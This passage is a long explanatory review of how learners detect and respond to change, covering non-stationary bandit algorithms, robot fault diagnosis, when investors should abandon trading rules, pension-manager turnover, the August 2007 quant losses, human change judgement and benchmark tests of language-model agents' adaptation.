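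In the example, B fails after about 50 rounds at 0.4. After B jumps to 0.9, A falls behind B by 0.3 a round and fails once 0.3n reaches √(2n), which takes about 23 rounds, so the jump counts as a shift. If B had risen to only 0.61, A would have taken 20,000 rounds to fail. If B then fell back after 1,000 rounds, staying with A would have lost the learner only ten points, and no shift would count.

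Suk and Kpotufe's algorithm achieves regret of order √(ST), where S is the number of significant shifts, without knowing S. This bound is never worse in order than those based on L or V, and it is much better when most changes are harmless. Like AdSwitch, the algorithm retries rejected options at random times. *Non-Stationary Lipschitz Bandits* (2025) applies the approach to a continuous range of options, such as prices, by dividing the range into bins and revisiting dropped bins.

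The bounds in the table leave out logarithms and the number of options, and assume that L and S are at least one. Most of the methods also require T as an input, though users can avoid this by starting with a short run and repeatedly doubling its length.

| Method | Regret | What the user must know | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounting or sliding window | √(LT) | L | Differences between options are not very small |
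| Scheduled restarts | V^(1/3)T^(2/3) | V | V is not close to zero |
| M-UCB | √(LT) | L and the smallest change | Changes are far apart |
| GLR-klUCB | √(LT) | Nothing about the changes | Changes are far apart |
| AdSwitch | √(LT) | Nothing about the changes | No condition on spacing |
| MASTER, as published | Smaller of √(LT) and V^(1/3)T^(2/3) + √T | Nothing about the changes | The underlying algorithm gives optimistic estimates |
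| Suk and Kpotufe | √(ST) | Nothing about the changes | No condition on spacing |

### Can MASTER's tests trigger?

The order of a regret bound describes how regret grows but leaves out constants, which can be enormous. *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?* (Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli, 2024) calculates these constants for MASTER and concludes that the algorithm's tests can't trigger in runs of any practical length.

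Payoffs lie between 0 and 1, so the differences that the tests measure can't exceed 1. The lower of the two thresholds is at least 18 × (log₂T + 1) × ln T/√T. For T = 100,000 rounds, that is about 11.5, so no sequence of payoffs could cross it. Gerogiannis and colleagues say that a run must last at least 1.24 billion rounds before the thresholds can be crossed. That figure is for the stricter test, and by the same formula the other could trigger from about 80 million rounds. Both figures are best cases, and with Wei and Luo's proposed settings the minimum is 143 billion rounds even for two options. MASTER's regret bound is also larger than T, and so gives no useful guarantee, until T exceeds about 4 × 10¹⁴.

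Gerogiannis and colleagues then simulated five options over 100,000 rounds, with about 10 to 3,200 changes, and repeated each setting 4,000 times. MASTER never declared a change. Its regret was similar to that of an algorithm that restarted with a probability of 5% each round. With ten evenly spaced changes of moderate size, GLR-klUCB declared 8.3 on average.

Versions without forced exploration did even better than GLR-klUCB on this problem. That result doesn't settle whether a learner should keep trying options that have done badly, because each change affected a random number of options, so the learner's current choice often changed too. A second problem was meant to be harder, because at each change only the worst option improved and became the best. But its options started within 0.005 of one another, and an ordinary algorithm keeps trying options that are so close together. Neither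 problem tests a learner that has almost stopped trying an option and then needs to detect that the option has improved.

The criticism later extended to the theory. *DAL* (Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues, 2025) still described MASTER's regret as order-optimal, but *DARLING* (Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli, 2026) reports an error in the proof. MASTER decides at random, at the start of each block, which copies will run. The proof assumes that the chance of a later copy running stays the same given that the block has not yet ended. But a block can end early because a copy triggered a test, so the fact that it is still going gives information about which copies ran. Gerogiannis and colleagues see no easy repair.

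The bound could still be true, and provable, even if this proof is invalid. All of this criticism comes from one research group, which has also developed a competing algorithm. But the argument about thresholds is easy to check and holds whether or not the proof can be repaired.

### DAL

*Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments* (Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes the competing algorithm, DAL, as a wrapper for any algorithm designed for a stationary setting. DAL tests directly whether payoffs have changed, whereas MASTER tests whether its learner is doing worse than theory allows.

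The learner first chooses a small set of actions to probe. Suppose a website chooses among 100 articles, each described by ten numbers, and the expected number of clicks is a weighted sum of those numbers. If the unknown weights change, the expected clicks must change for at least one of any ten articles whose descriptions are linearly independent. The website can therefore monitor ten such articles instead of all 100. Probes need more care when the learner sees only the total payoff of several items, because a rise in one item's payoff can cancel a fall in another's.

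DAL then works in cycles. It plays each probe once and adds the payoff to that probe's history. After each addition, a detector such as a generalized likelihood ratio test checks that history for a change. If the detector signals a change, DAL erases the histories, resets the learner and begins a new cycle. Otherwise, the learner makes its own choices for the rest of the cycle and learns only from those. The cycles become shorter after each restart, since frequent alarms suggest that changes are frequent.

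If the learner's regret in a stationary setting is of order √T, DAL's regret is of order √(LT), ignoring logarithmic factors. The proof assumes that every change noticeably affects at least one probe and that changes are far enough apart for the detector to collect data before and after each one.

Gerogiannis and colleagues tested DAL on 11 artificial benchmarks and on benchmarks built from nine real datasets, including click logs and share prices. The artificial benchmarks ran for 50,000 rounds, with an average of about 9, 76 or 660 changes. DAL had lower regret than the competing methods on the artificial benchmarks, particularly when changes were rare, and was best or close to best on the real data.

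Another test compared DAL with a discounting method on payoffs that drift at random. The discounting method was given the true total variation in advance. At the slowest drift, it had 3.4 times DAL's regret in one setting and 7.3 times in another. With faster drift, it had lower regret than DAL in two of the three settings, probably because the learner's estimates went out of date before the detector had enough evidence to trigger a restart.

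These results barely test forced exploration. On the linear benchmark, which has ten probes, the exploration-rate formula gives a first cycle of about 166,000 rounds if it uses natural logarithms. DAL would then play each probe once at the start and not again within the 50,000 rounds unless an alarm restarted it. The guarantee can't apply to these runs because it requires at least one full cycle before the first change. On benchmarks with a finite set of actions, DAL also monitored payoffs from the learner's own choices, and almost all the alarms must have come from those payoffs. That works well here because each change redraws the payoffs of nearly all actions, including the one the learner prefers. This version would find it much harder to detect a change like the commuter's bypass, which leaves her usual route as it was.

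In a separate experiment, the detector used only data from probes. With probes in a fixed order and a million rounds, DAL detected an average of 13.1 of 15.7 changes and took 7,482 rounds on average to detect each one. Gerogiannis and colleagues then used a bandit algorithm to choose the probes. The algorithm favours probes with the most evidence of change but still plays each one at least once per block. The average delay fell to 3,288 rounds, detections rose to 13.9 and regret fell by 13%. With 50,000 rounds, the algorithm also shortened delays, but regret was about the same as with the fixed order.

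### When actions lead to new situations

In reinforcement learning, an action affects the learner's next situation, or state, as well as its immediate reward. For the simulated agent that keeps fetching a key for an unlocked door, the rewards are the same as before, but walking up to the door without the key now leads to a different state.

DARLING adapts DAL to such problems. In most episodes, an ordinary learning algorithm chooses the actions. Every so often, DARLING runs a probing episode in which it acts at random and uses the data only to look for changes. For every combination of state, action and step, it monitors the average reward and the chance of moving to each next state. If either changes, it resets the learner at the end of the episode.

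Gerogiannis and colleagues proved that no algorithm can guarantee regret below the order of √(SAH³LT), where S is now the number of states, A the number of actions, H the number of steps in an episode and T the number of episodes. DARLING matches this order, apart from logarithmic factors, if changes are far enough apart and random actions reach every state with at least some minimum probability at each step. The second condition is demanding. If reaching the door takes 20 particular moves, with four choices each time, random actions get there in about one episode in a trillion.

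In tests on ten benchmarks with 50,000 episodes, DARLING earned more reward than all its competitors in every scenario, although almost none of the scenarios met the conditions of the proof. Much of this advantage may have come from the underlying learning algorithm rather than from detecting changes. With ten states, four actions and ten steps, the published formula gives about 19 probing episodes in 50,000 before the first restart, again assuming natural logarithms. Those episodes would yield 190 observations for 400 combinations of state, action and step, too few to detect most changes.

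### Options that wear out

A learner needs to explore less if rewards can only fall. In a rotting bandit problem, each option gives a smaller reward the more the learner uses it, as when a music service plays the same kind of song until the listener gets bored. An option's reward doesn't change while it is unused, so the learner doesn't need to keep checking rejected options for hidden improvements.

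A learner must notice when its current favourite option has worn out. It sees that option's payoffs anyway, but a long average includes payoffs from before the decline. Seznec and colleagues addressed this in 2020 with an algorithm called RAW-UCB. For each option, it averages the latest payoff, the latest two, the latest three and so on, and adds an uncertainty bonus to each average. Because payoffs never rise, old ones can make an option look too good but not too bad, so each of these figures is a valid upper estimate. The algorithm takes the lowest figure for each option and picks the option whose lowest figure is highest.

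In 2019, Seznec and colleagues proved that a similar algorithm has regret of order √(KT) when options wear out with use, about the same as if payoffs never changed. RAW-UCB also comes close to the best possible regret when payoffs fall over time regardless of use, as when news articles become outdated, and it doesn't require information about which kind of decline is occurring. No algorithm can do this once payoffs may also rise.

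### Dormant change and active probes

A bandit algorithm that explores at a steady rate will eventually try every option. A robot arm or an aircraft can't experiment so freely, and a fault may stay hidden until a new task requires the faulty part. In *Diagnose, Recover, Certify*, Nguyen and Huynh (2026) study how an agent can prepare for such faults with a few deliberate tests.

They call a change dormant under the agent's current policy if

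Pr(observations | change, policy) = Pr(observations | no change, policy)

for everything the agent could observe until the next task arrives. Suppose a motor's strength is g, so that a command of size u produces a movement of gu. A healthy motor has g = 1 and a damaged one might have g = 0.35. If the current task never uses that motor, u is always zero, and so is gu, whatever the damage.

More data from the current policy can't help in this situation, because the likelihood ratio is exactly 1 for any observations. A CUSUM therefore never leaves its starting point, and a Bayesian's beliefs about whether the motor is damaged stay at her prior. To find out, the agent has to do something its current policy wouldn't do.

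Nguyen and Huynh's agent has a library of short test movements, each designed to use one motor or other mechanism. It may run a limited number of them before the next task is known. It has a model of how a healthy system and one with a typical fault would respond. After each test, it measures how far the actual response departs from the healthy prediction in the direction that the fault would cause. It sorts this measurement into one of several categories and updates the probability that each mechanism is at fault. It chooses the next test by the expected reduction in the risk of a bad decision, relative to the resources the test uses.

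The agent also estimates how bad the fault is, separately and only from tests whose category makes a fault in that mechanism more likely. Otherwise, ordinary noise in a healthy motor could make it confidently estimate damage that doesn't exist. A few more tests can improve the estimate.

It then strengthens its commands to compensate. It would double the command to a motor that was certain to have half its normal strength. If half strength and full strength were equally likely, it would multiply the command by only 1.2, the value that minimizes the expected squared error.

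When the new task arrives, the agent predicts its return with the corrected commands and subtracts a margin for uncertainty. If a 10% chance of error is acceptable, the margin is three standard deviations of the prediction. The agent goes ahead if the result is above a required minimum, and otherwise uses a safe fallback policy. The 10% figure holds only if the agent's model is accurate, and the method assumes that at most one mechanism has changed.

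Nguyen and Huynh compared the method with seven others on six simulated robots, and it had the highest return on four. On a two-legged running robot called HalfCheetah, it detected 75% of faults, against 33.5% for the best alternative, but on a simulated humanoid it detected 16.5%, against 24%. These rates come only from trials with a fault, so they don't measure how often the method gives false alarms.

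Better detection didn't always mean better performance. On a four-legged robot, the method detected 55.5% of faults, but a competing method that detected only 6% had the highest return, by a tiny margin (0.977 against 0.973). Detecting a fault helps only if the agent can correct it and the fault would affect the next task.

The advantage was largest for severe faults. On four of the robots, with a motor at 20% of its strength, the method's return was 0.85, compared with 0.69 for the best alternative. In two other simulators, it did no better than the best alternatives when the motor kept 70% of its strength, because the response to a test was hard to distinguish from noise.

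The choice between acting and falling back was less reliable than one would expect from the design. In one set of tests with unfamiliar levels of damage, the predicted minimum return was too high 27% of the time, even though the agent chose the fallback in 64% of cases. When Nguyen and Huynh let every test affect the estimate of damage, the agent fell back only 15% of the time and its average regret was slightly lower, but the predicted minimum was too high 29% of the time. An operator who can tolerate an occasional failure might prefer the second version, but one whose robot works near people would probably want a larger safety margin than either provides.

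## When it is right to persist

Whether an investor should drop a rule after an alarm also depends on whether they have a better alternative and how much reason they had to doubt the rule beforehand. Two investors can therefore get the same alarm from the same returns and rightly make opposite choices.

### How much two flat years prove

The investor with a Sharpe ratio of 1 and two flat years wanted to know how likely it was that her rule still worked. Bayes' rule gives the answer:

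odds after the results = odds before the results × likelihood ratio

The odds are the probability that the edge is gone divided by the probability that it is intact. Two flat years give a likelihood ratio of e, about 2.7, as in the CUSUM calculation.

If she had thought beforehand that there was a 10% chance the edge had gone, which might suit a private rule with a sound reason behind it, the odds would rise from 1 to 9, or 0.11, to 0.30, a probability of 23%. If she had started at 50%, as she might with a published rule that had recently become easy to copy, the probability would now be 73%.

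This calculation assumes that any failure came before the two years began. If the edge disappeared halfway through, the rule was still working during the first flat year, so only the second counts as evidence of failure and the ratio is about 1.6. If returns were flat throughout, the ratio averaged over every possible date within the two years is e − 1, or about 1.7. The two probabilities would then be 16% and 63%.

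The calculation also assumes that the rule has kept either all of its edge or none. Published strategies lose a little under half of their Sharpe ratio on average, so she should allow for partial decay. Two flat years are 2.1 times as probable with half the edge as with all of it. If she began by giving equal probability to a full edge, half an edge and no edge, the two flat years would change those probabilities to 17%, 36% and 47%, and her expected return would be 3.5% a year.

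Evidence other than a trading rule's returns can change an investor's mind about the rule much faster. Suppose the rule profits because a regulation forces some funds to sell shares every December, and the government repeals the regulation. If she thinks such news is 20 times as likely when a rule has lost its edge as when it still works, the announcement should change her mind as much as six years of flat returns would.

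### What each mistake costs

Suppose it costs her 2% of her capital a year to run the rule, for data, software and staff, and her return figures leave this out. A healthy rule then earns a net 8% above cash, and one without an edge loses 2%. If p is the probability that the edge has gone, her expected gain in percent a year is

8(1 − p) − 2p = 8 − 10p.

Her expected return above cash from staying is 5.7% when p is 23% and 0.7% when p is 73%. Staying is still slightly better in the second case, though 0.7% is a small reward for a volatility of 10%. She breaks even when p is 80%, because dropping a rule that still works costs her four times as much as keeping one that has stopped working.

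She can also keep using the rule but put less money in it. Investors often size a position in proportion to its expected return divided by its variance. Before running costs, the expected return at 73% is 2.7% instead of 10%, so she would keep about a quarter of her original position.

If she could move to another rule that should earn 4% a year after its own costs, the break-even probability would fall to 40%. She should then stay if the probability that her current rule has stopped working is 23%, and leave if it is 73%. If the move costs 2% once and she expects to keep the new rule for four years, the cost is 0.5% a year and the break-even probability rises to 45%.

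The table gives the number of flat years after which she should leave. It uses the simple version of Bayes' rule, in which any failure happened before the flat spell began, and leaves out what she might learn by waiting.

| Alternative | 10% chance of failure beforehand | 25% chance | 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | 7.2 years | 5.0 years | 2.8 years |
| Another rule earning 4% | 3.6 years | 1.4 years | Leave at once |
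| The same rule, with a switching cost of 2% | 4.0 years | 1.8 years | Leave at once |

A conventional significance test doesn't account for how much worse one mistake is than another. In *False (and Missed) Discoveries in Financial Economics*, Harvey and Liu (2020) consider an investor who thinks hiring an unskilled manager is five times as bad as missing a skilled one. Current methods ignore how often they miss skilled managers, so Harvey and Liu simulate how often a given performance cutoff leads to each mistake. The investor can then pick the cutoff with the balance she wants. They also found that a well-known test of mutual funds often concludes that no manager has skill even when a substantial fraction do. A pension fund that dismissed everyone who failed such a test would lose many good managers.

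Expected returns are a poor guide to whether an investor should persist with a strategy if a loss could bankrupt her, because she would have no capital left to earn later gains. A strategy with a 3% chance of ruin each year has a 46% chance of ruin within twenty years. She should first reduce her position until she could survive the worst plausible loss, and then ask whether the strategy still has an edge.

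### The value of waiting

Stopping is often harder to undo than continuing. Suppose a ferry company will lose $1 million on a route this year, and its licence ends after next year. There is an even chance that a new factory will open nearby. The route will make $3 million next year if the factory opens and lose $3 million if it doesn't. The expected profit next year is zero, so continuing seems to mean an expected loss of $1 million.

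But the company can close the route next year if the factory doesn't open. Its expected profit from continuing is therefore −1 + ½ × 3 + ½ × 0 = $0.5 million. Being able to decide later adds $1.5 million to that figure, an amount economists call option value. If the company could close now and reopen next year at a cost of c million dollars, its expected profit from closing would be ½ × (3 − c) million dollars. It should close now if reopening costs less than $2 million, and otherwise accept this year's loss.

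In 1989 the economist Avinash Dixit analysed a firm that has to pay to enter or leave a market where the price constantly changes. He showed that the firm should enter only when the price is well above its costs, and then stay until the price is well below them. Between those two prices, it should continue what it is already doing.

A simplified version works for the investor. Suppose her estimate of the rule's advantage over cash moves up and down at random, with a standard deviation of s percentage points over a year, and it costs her k percent to get into the rule or out of it. She should leave when the advantage falls to −h and return when it rises to +h, where

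h ≈ (3ks²/2)^(1/3).

When the chance that her rule has failed is between 23% and 73%, a year of returns typically moves her estimate by about two points. If the switching cost k is 1%, the shortfall h at which she should leave is about 1.8 points. An investor who ignored the chance of learning more would leave at a shortfall of only 0.05 points, the yearly interest on the switching cost at 5%. Even a small switching cost justifies a good deal of patience, because h varies with the cube root of k. If k fell to an eighth of its size, h would only halve.

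Waiting is valuable only if she will learn something. If nothing could change her estimate, s would be zero and she would have no reason to accept an expected loss. If she can get back in cheaply, she might do best to sell and use public prices to track how the rule would have performed, in case the old conditions return. The ferry company has a stronger reason to continue, because it might lose its crew and its place in the harbour if it stopped.

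People can also persist because of sunk costs, which they have already paid and can't recover. If the investor spent $200,000 on developing her rule, the money is gone whether she stays or leaves, so it shouldn't affect her choice. The same is true of the losses since the rule's last peak. But if she would have to spend the $200,000 again to restart the rule later, that future cost is a good reason not to close it hastily.

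These two motives can be hard to tell apart from outside. Between −h and +h, a sensible investor keeps a rule she wouldn't start using today, and so does one who can't bear to write off what she has already spent. The difference is whether an investor can name a cost she would have to pay in the future.

### Pension plans that fired their managers

Goyal and Wahal (2008), in *The Selection and Termination of Investment Managers by Plan Sponsors*, studied how 3,400 plan sponsors, such as companies and public bodies with pension plans, hired and replaced investment managers from 1994 to 2003. Sponsors tended to hire managers who had recently beaten their benchmarks by a wide margin, but those managers didn't keep beating them after being hired. Sponsors that replaced a manager would have earned about the same by keeping the old one.

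LeCompte's *Hiring and Firing Investment Managers* gives figures from a 2006 draft of a paper that was later published. Newly hired managers of American shares had beaten their benchmarks by a total of 12.0% in the three years before sponsors hired them, but by 0.7% in the three years after. Managers whom sponsors had fired for poor returns beat theirs by 4.3% over the next three years. In 660 matched decisions, sponsors would have done better on average if they had kept their old managers. The published paper found no difference between staying and switching, before counting the cost of the switch, which LeCompte says might be 1% to 2%.

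These sponsors seem to have overestimated how well new managers would perform. If a new manager had kept beating the benchmark by 4% a year, the gains would have covered a 2% switching cost in six months. A gain of 0.7% over three years would not have covered it. International managers were an exception, beating the benchmark by 15.5% before they were hired and 9.8% afterward.

Later studies also found that sponsors' choices turned out poorly. *Choosing Investment Managers* (Goyal, Wahal and Yavuz, 2020) examined decisions about $1.6 trillion between 2002 and 2017. The firms that sponsors chose went on to earn significantly less than firms they had passed over. Past returns and personal connections between the sponsor's staff and the firm's both influenced the choice. The magazine Institutional Investor describes another study, by Stewart and colleagues, in which the previous year's best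 managers attracted almost twice as much new money as the worst. The best managers then did 3.2 percentage points worse than the others in the first year, and 1.9 points a year worse over three years.

This doesn't mean the sponsors should have kept every manager. They fired managers for many reasons besides poor returns, and some of those decisions can have been good even if the average one was not. The studies also compare the old manager with a replacement who had usually done well just before being hired. A sponsor could have avoided paying for that recent success by moving to a cheap index fund.

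There is evidence that investors do badly when they stay with a poor fund that doesn't change. Bessler, Blake and colleagues (2018), in *Fund Flows, Manager Changes, and Performance Persistence*, followed 6,207 American share funds between 1992 and 2011. Among the tenth of funds with the worst returns each year, those that replaced their manager and had large withdrawals did 1.92 percentage points better the following year, adjusted for risk, than those with neither. Large withdrawals alone went with an improvement of about 1.2 points, and a new manager alone with about 0.4.

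Withdrawals can help because a smaller fund can trade without moving prices so much. The previous year's best funds went on to beat the worst by 4.08 percentage points a year when investors left their money in place and the managers stayed, but the difference disappeared when both the money and the managers moved. Funds that replace their managers may also differ from other funds in ways that affect returns, so the new manager may not be responsible for all of the improvement.

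This complicates the finding about pension plans, because a sponsor that fires a manager also withdraws its money, which may be part of why the manager's results improve. Goyal and Wahal's comparison uses what the fired managers earned, so it may overstate what sponsors would have earned by keeping them.

### August 2007

During one week in August 2007, several hedge funds that traded shares using quantitative models lost far more than their models allowed for. Khandani and Lo (2007) studied the episode in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* by simulating a simple strategy. Each day, the strategy buys shares that did worse than average the day before and bets against those that did better, so it profits when these price moves reverse.

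The strategy lost 1.16% on Tuesday, 2.83% on Wednesday and 2.86% on Thursday, or 6.85% in total. It gained 5.92% on Friday and finished the week down only 0.43%. An investor who held on from Tuesday to Friday lost 0.93%, while one who halved her position after Wednesday lost about 2.5% and one who sold everything on Thursday evening lost 6.85%.

Khandani and Lo think a large fund or bank trading desk started the losses by selling its shares quickly, perhaps because a lender demanded cash. This moved prices against every fund with similar holdings. Some of those funds had rules requiring them to cut positions after a loss, and their sales caused further losses. Khandani and Lo stress that this explanation is tentative, since they had no access to the funds' records.

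The speed of the loss suggested that something besides a vanished edge was causing it. The strategy had earned about 0.15% a day the year before, so losing that edge would have reduced its expected return over three days by less than half a percentage point. Something else had to account for the other 6 points or so. An investor who understood this on Thursday evening still couldn't know when the selling would stop.

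Many funds couldn't have waited anyway, because they had borrowed to enlarge their positions. At 8 to 1 leverage, the simulated strategy's returns are four times as large, and the three-day loss is about 27%. A fund whose lenders tolerated losses of up to 20% would have had to sell on Thursday and miss Friday's gain.

The same strategy shows the danger of persisting too long. Its average return fell from 1.38% a day in 1995 to 0.44% in 2000 and 0.13% in the first eight months of 2007. These figures leave out trading costs, which would have been very high, but the decline is clear. Khandani and Lo attribute the decline to increasing competition, better technology and changes in the market, and argue that funds borrowed more to keep up the returns their investors expected. A fund would have needed more than ten times as much leverage in 2007 to match the strategy's 1995 return. By borrowing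 more to continue with the strategy, funds made themselves less able to survive a bad week.

In a second paper, also called *What happened to the quants in August 2007?*, Khandani and Lo (2011) simulated portfolios based on five measures of whether shares were cheap. They found that the trouble began in July and lasted until the end of the year. A fast-trading market-making strategy, however, was profitable before and after the August week. An investor who expected every quantitative strategy to recover by that Friday would therefore have been too optimistic.

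### How people judge change

In the late 1970s, the bicycle maker Schwinn dismissed mountain bikes as a fad. It was slow to make one, lost its lead in the American market and eventually went bankrupt. In the late 1980s, Xerox saw Japanese chip makers moving to X-ray-based manufacturing and shifted significant resources to follow them, but the industry never made the change. Massey and Wu (2005), in *Detecting Regime Shifts*, use these cases to introduce the two possible errors, which are missing a real change and reacting to one that never comes. They warn that the cases should be interpreted with caution. Both decisions are easy to criticize now that the outcomes are known.

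Massey and Wu therefore ran experiments in which the right answer was known. A computer drew red or blue balls from a mostly red bin, and before any draw it could switch permanently to a mostly blue one. The students knew the mix of colours in each bin and the chance of a switch. In the most stable setting, which also had the noisiest signals, the first bin was 60% red and the chance of a switch was 2.5% per draw. In the least stable setting, which had the clearest signals, the first bin was 90% red and the chance of a switch was 20% per draw.

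In one experiment, 50 students predicted the colour of each ball. They changed their predictions 42% more often than someone using Bayes' rule perfectly would have. In the stable and noisy setting, they first predicted blue when the true chance that the bin had changed averaged only 11%. In the unstable setting with clear signals, that chance averaged 90%.

These two percentages exaggerate the errors somewhat. In the second setting, a single blue ball raises the chance to about 75%, so even a perfect predictor would not switch at 50%. In the first, the chance is low most of the time, so a student who occasionally guesses blue will usually do so when it is low. But Massey and Wu also fitted a model that allows for random choices and found the same pattern.

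People don't overreact in every task. When 40 other students stated the probability of a switch instead of predicting colours, they reacted too little in 11 of 12 settings. Massey and Wu argue that reactions differ between settings because people pay too much attention to the latest signals, and too little to how reliable those signals are and how often things change.

For example, the probability that the bin has changed after two blue balls in a row depends heavily on the bins and the chance of a switch. If the bins are 60% and 40% red and the chance of a switch is 5%, the probability is 17%. If the bins are 90% and 10% red and the chance of a switch is 20%, the probability is 97%. *Learning to detect change* (Li, Massey and Wu, 2025) gives the second figure as 92%, but its formula produces that result for a 10% chance of a switch. Someone who answers 60% in both cases overreacts in the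 first and underreacts in the second.

To test whether practice helps, Li and colleagues gave each of 240 students 20 rounds in a single setting and told them after each round when the bin had changed. Practice weakened the pattern only a little. Students learned most where signals were clear, which is where people are least prone to overreact. An investor gets noisier feedback and may judge only a few failing rules in her career, so she is unlikely to learn much from experience.

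Kremer, Moritz and Siemsen (2011), in *Demand Forecasting Behavior*, found similar errors among people forecasting from past figures. They overreact to their forecast errors in stable settings, where misjudging the response does more harm, and underreact in unstable ones. Trading returns are very noisy and most rules don't change from one month to the next, so the investor should expect to be too impatient. The owner of a popular website, who sees thousands of visits a day in a fast-changing market, should worry more about being too slow.

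### Exit conditions set in advance

Before she starts, the investor could decide when she will stop. She might write down that she will drop her rule after four flat years, the figure in the table for a 10% chance of failure and a switching cost of 2%. This protects her from selling after two bad months. It also makes it harder for her to keep a failed rule because of what she has already spent on it, or to find a new excuse each time the losses grow. Firms have another reason to set limits, because a manager whose pay depends on a strategy has an interest in continuing it.

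The limit should depend on her alternatives as well as the rule's record. Two flat years fall just within Rej and colleagues' 5% drawdown limit, so by that test she would continue. But if she had started with a 50% chance of failure and could earn 4% elsewhere at no switching cost, she should have left before the flat years began.

A fixed limit can force a bad decision when new information arrives. If the government repeals the regulation behind her rule, she shouldn't wait for four flat years to pass. Limits on losses caused the opposite problem in August 2007, when they made funds sell because other funds were selling. If many funds use similar limits, the first sales can move prices far enough to trigger the rest, so a limit that would be sensible for one fund alone can increase everyone's losses.

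Someone who writes down the likely causes of a strategy's decline, as well as its results, does not always have to wait for poor results before reviewing it. For example, a sponsor can see staff leave and the fund grow, two of the causes of decline that Van Hemert and colleagues name. It could agree to review a manager when the main analyst leaves or the fund doubles in size, rather than wait years for the damage to show in the returns.

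Exceptions are harder to design, because after almost any loss someone can explain why this one is different. She could allow herself to override a limit only for reasons she listed beforehand, such as clear signs that other funds are being forced to sell, and only if a colleague with no stake in the rule agrees. Or she could halve the position automatically at the limit and decide about the rest a month later. In the August example, halving the position after Wednesday would have cost about 1.5 percentage points more than keeping all of it, while selling everything would have cost about 3 more.

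A trader should allow no exceptions to a limit that protects her from bankruptcy. If she abandons a rule that still works, she can usually buy back in at a cost of a percent or two, but after a loss she can't afford, she won't have the money to try again.

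## How well language-model agents notice and adapt

In a language-model agent, a language model repeatedly chooses an action, such as running a command or sending a payment, and reads the result before choosing the next one. Its weights, the numbers set in training, usually stay fixed while it works. Run and Ding (2026) explain in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* that such an agent can adapt only through its context, the text the model receives as input, which includes instructions, recent results and stored notes. When conditions change, some of that text becomes out of date, and the agent has to work out which parts.

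None of the main experiments on this problem includes the strongest public models of December 2026, so the best current agents may do better than the figures here suggest.

### Two planets with changing odds

Massey and Wu's students reacted too quickly to noisy signals, but language models reacted too slowly in a similar game, as Wang, Ward and Zhang found in *Comparative reversal learning reveals rigid adaptation in LLMs under non-stationary uncertainty* (2026). In each of 250 rounds, a model chose one of two planets and won or lost 100 gold coins. At first, one planet won 80% of the time and the other 20%. Later, the odds could reverse or become even. The odds changed once the model had picked the better planet in at least seven of its last ten choices, or after 16 rounds if it hadn't.

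The models' prompt included a warning that the better planet might change several times. In one version the odds followed a fixed cycle, and in the other each new set was picked at random. Each model played each version 200 times. In the table, perseveration is the number of rounds in a row that a player kept choosing the previously better planet after a change.

| Player | Changed planet after a loss | Perseveration (rounds) | Regret after a change (coins) | Wins in 250 rounds |
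|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2, fixed cycle | 4% | 19.6 | 812 | 84 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, random | 4% | 27.4 | 460 | 118 |
| Gemini-3-Flash, fixed cycle | 24% | 7.2 | 403 | 126 |
| Gemini-3-Flash, random | 21% | 10.1 | 317 | 136 |
| GPT-5.2, fixed cycle | 24% | 7.3 | 459 | 120 |
| GPT-5.2, random | 21% | 10.9 | 369 | 131 |
| People, in another task | 50% | 2.9 | 354 | 137 |

A single loss is a weak reason to leave, because even the better planet loses one round in five. If a player is sure of her planet and the odds reverse about once every ten rounds, one loss raises the probability of a reversal to 31%, and a second in a row raises it to 71%. She should leave after two losses in a row, which takes about three rounds on average once her planet has turned bad, but the models took seven or more.

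Persisting longer didn't always lead to more regret. In the random version, Gemini-3-Flash had less regret than people, although it persisted more than three times as long. People changed planets after half of their losses, so they probably left good planets too often. But the comparison is rough, because the human figures come from a different task, which the study labels "Task 2" and doesn't describe. The models also had to answer with a single letter, which left them no room to reason in writing about what a loss meant.

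A player who chose at random would win 125 rounds on average. DeepSeek-V3.2 did worse than that in both versions, and GPT-5.2 did worse in the fixed cycle. The totals are low partly because players lose the better planet soon after finding it.

Wang and colleagues conclude that unpredictable changes made the models more rigid, because perseveration was higher in the random version. Their published formula may exaggerate this effect. In the random version, the old favourite can become the better planet again after a period of even odds, and about a quarter of new favourites arise this way. The formula counts a player who stays with that planet as persevering, even though staying is correct. In the fixed cycle the favourite always changes, so the perseveration figures for that version are easier to interpret.

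They also fitted a learning model to the choices. For DeepSeek-V3.2, a loss moved a planet's estimated value only about 3% of the way towards the new result. Gemini-3-Flash learned about equally from wins and losses, but it picked the planet with the higher estimate much more consistently than people did, so it rarely tried the other one. Under a second learning model, which also adjusts the value of the planet not chosen, Gemini-3-Flash learned less than half as fast from losses as from wins. The explanation for its rigidity therefore depends on which learning model one accepts.

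### Working out what changed

In the planet game, an agent only has to work out which option is better now. An agent with a more complicated strategy also has to find out which part of the strategy has failed. *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 256 simulated episodes set in finance, healthcare, cybersecurity and manufacturing.

Suppose the agent's job is to respond to suspicious logins. Each case lists several facts about a login, and the agent picks one of four responses, ranging from mild to strict. A hidden rule determines how much each response earns. Some facts call for a stricter response, some for a milder one, and others are irrelevant. Before each batch of cases, the agent can invent test cases and see how much each response would earn.

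At some point the rule changes without notice. One fact stops mattering, a new one replaces it, and a third reverses its effect. The agent sees what its responses earned, but completed cases disappear from its context. So it can notice that its earnings have fallen, but it has to run tests to learn why.

On a scale where random choices score 0 and perfect choices score 100, Gemini-3.8-Flash scored 67.3, GPT-6 Sol 61.9 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash 52.9. The other five models, including GPT-6 Luna, scored between 8 and 38. Scores were 6.2 points higher on average when the rule stayed the same throughout, and 9.4 points higher when the rule changed but completed cases stayed in view. Forcing agents to run more tests lowered the average by 2.0 points. The agents seem to have had at least as much trouble choosing informative tests as coping with the change.

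The six models that had learned something useful before the rule changed lost an average of 26.9 points in the next batch, and they finished 6.9 to 19.2 points below their earlier level. One of them, GPT-6 Sol, barely improved its overall score when the rule stayed the same. Wang, Lai and colleagues say it was already near its ceiling, but that is hard to reconcile with a lasting loss of at least 6.9 points.

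Agents were worse at spotting reversed effects than replaced facts. They identified the replacement but missed the reversal in 17.7% of episodes, and did the opposite in only 4.1%. A reversal is harder to identify because the agent must learn the direction of the effect correctly before the change and then relearn it afterward. Missing a reversal can also do more harm than missing a new fact, because the agent then treats a warning sign as reassurance instead of just lacking some information.

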